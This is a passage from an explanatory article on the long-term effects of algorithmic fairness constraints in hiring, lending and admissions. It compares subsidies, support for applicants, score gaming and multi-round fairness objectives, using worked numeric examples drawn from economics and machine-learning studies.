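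Even a little of that help opens a permanent gap between groups that began equal, and which group leads is random. Equality is then an unstable equilibrium, so a constraint that achieved it would have to stay in place to preserve it. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where ability varied continuously instead of taking only two values.

Population size matters less here than it might seem. Chance gaps are tiny in a large population, but the model gives the full advantage to whichever group is ahead, even by one person. This is a strong assumption, since a group with a negligible lead probably has no better contacts than the other. If the advantage were proportional to the lead and weak enough, small gaps would close on their own, and equality could last after the constraint is lifted.

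## What works better than constraining each decision?

A fairness constraint changes whom an institution accepts and relies on everyone else to adjust. A government can instead change what acceptance is worth, how difficult or expensive it is to qualify, or what happens to people after a decision. It can also judge an institution by its results over many years rather than after each round.

### Paying employers or paying applicants

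Coate and Loury compared two subsidies that a government could offer with no more information than it needs to enforce the equal-selection rule. One pays employers for each member of group B they select, and the other pays the members of B who are selected. Who gets the money matters in this model because the law requires equal pay for both groups in the same job, so wages can't adjust to cancel the difference as they would in an ordinary market.

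This example uses the test with scores from 0 to 1. Employers gain 1 unit from hiring a qualified applicant and lose 1 from hiring an unqualified one, and the job is worth 1 unit to an applicant. A quarter of each group can qualify at a cost of 0.4, and everyone else's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2. A group can then settle with either 20% or 56% of its members qualified. Here, group A is at 56% and group B is at 20%.

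| Subsidy for each member of B selected | B's qualification rate while it lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to employers | 24% | 20% |
| 0.05 to members of B | 24% | 20% |
| 0.1 to employers | 55% | 56% |
| 0.1 to members of B | 58% | 56% |
| 0.95 to employers | 14% | 20% |
| 0.5 to members of B | 67% | 56% |

The smallest subsidies help only while they last. People with a cost of 0.4 qualify without a subsidy only if employers believe that more than about 28% of B is qualified, and the smallest subsidies never get B that far. A larger payment of 0.1 to members of B leads only a few more people to qualify at first, but employers notice the improvement and lower the standard they set for B. Once about 24% of B is qualified, the lower standard and the payment together make qualifying worthwhile for people with a cost of 0.4, and B overtakes A. Coate and Loury suggest then phasing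 the payment out gradually, which leaves the groups equal.

The largest employer subsidy backfires. It reduces the cost of an unqualified hire from B to only 0.05 units, so employers accept anyone from B who scores above 0.13. At that standard, 75% of B's unqualified applicants get in, so they have little reason to train. A payment to members of B can't backfire this way, because it raises the return to qualifying whatever standard employers set.

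Coate and Loury also argue that no employer subsidy can eliminate the stereotype when A's standard is already lenient, as it is here. This is true while employers are receiving the money, since B's rate always stays below A's. But the subsidy of 0.1 brings B close enough to reach 56% by itself afterwards. An employer subsidy can therefore work if the government gets the amount right, just as a modest selection target worked where full equality failed. Paying members of B is safer because the government can overshoot without making them less qualified. (Neither payment helps if employers select nobody from B.)

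In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, firms received temporary subsidies, and discrimination returned when the subsidies ended. The experiment did not test payments to workers, so Coate and Loury's preference for such payments is based on theory.

### Making it cheaper to qualify

A government could also pay people to qualify, whether or not anyone later selects them. Coate and Loury note that this would easily break the stereotype, but they rule it out because a regulator can't observe how hard someone studies. If the regulator could, they think there would be a case for paying both groups. Each person who qualifies makes employers slightly less strict with the rest of the group, and people ignore this benefit to others when they decide whether to train.

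Some of the costs, such as school fees, are easier to observe. Liu and colleagues studied subsidies for these costs in the 2019 model where an employer retrains its rule every year. They proved that, for a single group and a nearly perfect test, a large enough cut in costs at every level leads to at least as many qualified people as in any equilibrium before the subsidy.

The benefit is less certain when the best test differs by group. In the earlier two-test example, the employer used the rule that suited A, and only 24% of B qualified because B's costs ran from 0 to 2. If a subsidy reduces B's highest cost to 1.5, B's rate rises to 32% under the same rule and A's stays at 80%. The subsidy also makes a second outcome stable, in which the employer uses B's rule and 53% of B and 48% of A qualify. B is better off in both outcomes, but A can lose, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An employer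 that already uses A's rule has no reason to change, so the subsidy alone would probably raise B's rate only to 32%.

Loury (2000), in *Who Cares about Racial Inequality?*, made a similar proposal called developmental affirmative action. An institution would help Black applicants meet the common standard instead of lowering it for them. Examples include summer workshops in science, management advice for new Black-owned businesses that then bid for contracts on equal terms, and provisional university places for students who first raise their grades at a community college. The help should be brief and end before recipients compete with everyone else.

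Loury's case for this goes beyond incentives to train. A supervisor under pressure to promote Black workers may overlook their mistakes, so those workers miss criticism that would help them improve. A lower standard can also harm the reputation of people whose own hiring outcome it doesn't change. Suppose that chances of success in B range evenly from 0 to 100%, and that outsiders see only who was hired. If the employer requires a 60% chance, those it hires average 80% and those it rejects average 30%. If it lowers the requirement to 40%, the averages fall to 70% and 20%. Outsiders now think less of everyone in B except those with chances between 40% and 60%, who are hired because of the change.

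The lecture does not measure whether such programmes work. The programmes still take race into account, which Loury defends. After the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, an American university probably could not reserve provisional places by race, but it could offer them to students from poor schools.

### Helping people after a decision

Support can also come after people have been accepted or rejected. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their 2020 model, raising people's chance of becoming or staying qualified after either decision raises their group's long-run qualification rate, provided the model has only one equilibrium.

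In the earlier leg-up example, B's rate settled at 43% under the constraint, and an unqualified person had a 10% chance of qualifying in the year after a rejection. If a course for rejected applicants doubled that chance, the rate would settle at 50%. If acceptance instead makes people complacent, a constraint widens the gap between groups. For that case, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the constraint with help for accepted people to stay qualified.

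Support can close gaps that no choice of standards can. With the chances in the leg-up illustration, B's long-run qualification rate would be 20% if the institution rejected everyone, 60% if it accepted everyone, and somewhere in between under any other policy. If A's rate stays above 65% under every policy, the groups can't become equal until something changes B's chances. Raising an accepted, qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 80% to 90% would raise B's maximum rate from 60% to 75%.

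A higher rate for B doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, since A may benefit from the same support. In the 2020 simulation with credit scores, making loans more helpful to unqualified borrowers always raised repayment rates. Without a fairness constraint, this changed the gap between Black and white borrowers a lot when people who could repay before a rejection could usually still repay after it, but only slightly when they usually lost that ability.

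### When help raises only the score

All these forms of support depend on making people more qualified. But much of what people can buy, such as coaching in exam technique, raises their scores without making them more qualified. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that subsidizing this kind of gaming can leave both groups worse off.

In their model, an institution publishes a standard, and people then decide whether to pay to raise their scores, but their qualifications never change. Raising a score costs members of B more, and the institution must use one standard for everyone. Because members of A can inflate their scores further, the institution's only mistakes are accepting unqualified people from A and rejecting qualified people from B.

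In one example, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. People in group A are qualified if their true score is at least 0.4, while people in group B need only 0.3 because the test is biased against them. The institution can choose to pay part of group B's gaming costs.

| | No subsidy | Institution pays 44% of B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Lowest true score accepted in A | 0.272 | 0.400 |
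| Lowest true score accepted in B | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Cost to a member of B with a true score of 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The subsidy lets more members of B reach a high score, so the institution can raise the standard enough to keep out A's unqualified applicants. But about 7% of B's qualified members can no longer get in. Those who do get in pay more than before, because the higher standard costs them more than the subsidy saves. A's members also pay more or lose their places. Only the institution gains, because it makes fewer damaging mistakes.

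Hu and colleagues found other examples like this one but stress that subsidies don't always have this effect. An institution can prevent it by promising to accept the same people as before. Liu and colleagues contrast paying for a place at a good high school, which changes what a student knows, with paying for SAT preparation, which may change only the score.

People can often choose between gaming and learning. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can do either. In the model, learning takes more effort than gaming, but it tends to raise the score further and makes an unqualified person qualified.

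Suppose gaming adds 10 points to a score and learning adds 30, and unqualified people score between 40 and 60. If the pass mark is 60, those above 50 can get in by gaming, and only those below 50 have a reason to learn. If the pass mark is 70, gaming isn't enough for any of them, so anyone who wants to get in has to learn. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under fairly restrictive conditions, that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher standard and that more people improve as a result. The drawback is that some qualified people, in this example those who score between 60 and 70, have to game the test to get in.

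A constraint that lowers B's standard has the opposite effect. If B's pass mark drops to 50, all of B's unqualified applicants can get in by gaming or by doing nothing. This is the patronizing effect again, and B's rising scores could also be mistaken for progress. The constraint can also fail to equalize selection rates, because a firm that equalizes them using the scores people had before they responded will find them unequal afterwards.

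In a simulation based on American credit scores, fairness constraints reduced improvement among Black applicants when the firm ignored gaming. A firm that anticipated gaming could meet the same constraints with more improvement in both groups. But the simulation exaggerates how much people can change their scores. According to the sources cited for it, genuine improvement raises a score by 45 to 85 points and gaming by 7 to 45, but the simulation treats these points as percentages of the whole scale. On the usual scale of 300 to 850, 85 points is only about 15% of the range. The simulation also makes changing a score equally hard for both groups, so it leaves out the inequality that caused the trouble in Hu and colleagues' model.

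### Setting the goal over many rounds

The most profitable way to meet a constraint this year may not be the best for later years. Zhang and colleagues proved that if acceptance helps people, setting standards below the most profitable level, while still meeting the constraint, leads to higher qualification rates in both groups. If acceptance makes people complacent, setting them above that level has the same effect. Either way, the institution gives up some profit now but may earn it back as more people qualify.

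Other researchers build this trade-off into the goal itself. Gohar and colleagues give a general form:

maximize the expected total gain over *T* rounds, subject to expected total fairness over those rounds ≥ *c*.

Under this rule, a lender may make loans that lose money this year if they produce better borrowers later. But because the rule applies to the total, the lender could treat one group badly for years and make up for it near the end. Adding a constraint on each round would limit this, but may not be enough to make the groups equal in the long run, as *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

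Reinforcement learning suits such a goal because it improves a policy by trial and error over many rounds. A 2023 method by Yin and coauthors, which Gohar and colleagues describe, adapts an algorithm that scores each option by the most optimistic estimate the data allow. This favors options with little data, much as Komiyama and Noda's hiring subsidy does. The SELLF method described earlier also uses reinforcement learning. In simulated lending, it closed most of the gap but reduced the lender's profit.

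### Fairness as an investment

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, by Jabbari and Wang, examines how much profit a fairness requirement costs over one round and over many. It extends the one-round lending model of 2018 and limits the gap between the groups' average scores after lending. The price of fairness is the worst-case share of profit the lender gives up to stay within that limit.

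In a single round, that share can be close to 100%, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose 1% of A is certain to repay, and everyone else in both groups is too risky to lend to. All the lender's profit comes from that 1%, but each repayment raises A's average score. If the rule forbids any increase in the gap, the lender can't keep this profit. The lender could bring A's average back down by making bad loans in A, but with the 2018 numbers it would lose 2 units on them for every unit it earned on the good loans.

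Over many rounds, the lender can invest in borrowers. With the same numbers, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses the lender 0.25 units on average, so a lender that looked only one round ahead would never make it. But the borrower can expect to gain about 19 points. If ten such loans made the borrower certain to repay, the lender would lose 2.5 units on them and then earn 1 unit on every later loan, so the early loss would hardly matter over 100 rounds.

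Chance complicates this plan. A quarter of such borrowers default on their first loan and lose 150 points, after which another loan may no longer be worthwhile. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple investment policies can narrow the gap with little sacrifice, but they need strong assumptions to account for such setbacks.

In one theorem, the lender keeps lending to people who have always repaid. The theorem applies only if the chance of default is very small for everyone whom a loan is expected to help. If the relevant gap in scores is a tenth of the scale, this chance must be well below 10%, but the lender in the example already profits from anyone whose chance of default is below 20%. The theorem therefore has little bearing on loans that such a lender would have to make at a loss.

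The other theorem allows riskier borrowers, but the lender must make many loans to each person before updating that person's score. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default removes 1, a 100-round plan requires about 70 loans per person per round. If a gap is caused by people whom a loan would be expected to harm, neither theorem guarantees that the gap will disappear.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Their investment policy, which chose loans for expected growth in scores, reduced the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including a policy that maximized each round's profit and one that forced the expected gap to zero every time. The simulation did not satisfy all the assumptions of the first theorem, so the result may hold more widely than the proof. However, the people in the simulation were invented, and Jabbari and Wang used real credit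 scores only to study a single round.

Jabbari and Wang's model, like the 2018 one, assumes that a lender never profits from a loan expected to lower the borrower's score, but the British payday lenders described earlier may have profited from such loans. Patience alone would not reconcile profit with fairness for a lender like that.

### Who pays for the early losses

Jabbari and Wang call the early loss a down payment and acknowledge that the lender has to be able to absorb it. Competition makes this harder. Once a borrower is certain to repay, a rival that made none of the early loans can offer them a lower interest rate, and the lender that lost 2.5 units may never recover them. Employers face the same problem when a competitor hires away the workers they trained.

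A government could cover the loss, since it benefits from the person's improvement whichever lender they choose later. In the example, it would have to pay 0.25 units per loan for ten rounds. Like an employer subsidy, the payment would have to be set carefully. If the government paid the lender 4 units for each loan, the lender would lose nothing on defaults and could profit from lending to people whom a loan would harm.

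### When nobody knows how people will respond

A long-term policy also needs a forecast of how people will respond to it. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, existing reinforcement-learning methods for long-term fairness apply when the institution already knows how decisions change people, or when it can explore at random while it learns. Exploring means giving some people decisions that the institution expects to be worse, to see what happens to them. It can also take a very long time, because a college that admits one class a year would need a century to complete 100 rounds, which a video game can run in minutes.

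*Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (2022) proposes adjusting a policy using people's feedback on the decisions and the long-term effects observed so far. The institution doesn't need a model of the population to predict how people will respond, but it still has to wait for the effects, and people have to live with the early versions of the policy. Limited trials, such as Karlan and Zinman's random approval of marginal applicants, reduce that burden because they affect few people and can end as soon as the answer is clear.

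The usual alternative is to learn in a simulator, but the result then depends on its designer's assumptions. In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024), for example, several institutions each try to select high-scoring applicants while keeping the minority share of their selections close to a target. If selecting more minority applicants always encourages more to apply, the applicant pool and the selections both reach the target. Under the slightly different assumption that people respond to role models, the same policy makes the number of minority applicants fall steadily. Coordinating the institutions' decisions can reverse the decline.

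An institution can test a policy in several simulators built on different assumptions and reject it if it does serious harm in any plausible one. Demographic parity would often fail this test, since it narrows the gap in qualifications under a leg-up effect but widens it under a lack of motivation. Help that makes people more likely to qualify does better, because it raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the models of both Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, which use different explanations of why people qualify. To rely on that result, an institution would have to check that the people it helped had learned something, using a measure they had no reason to game.
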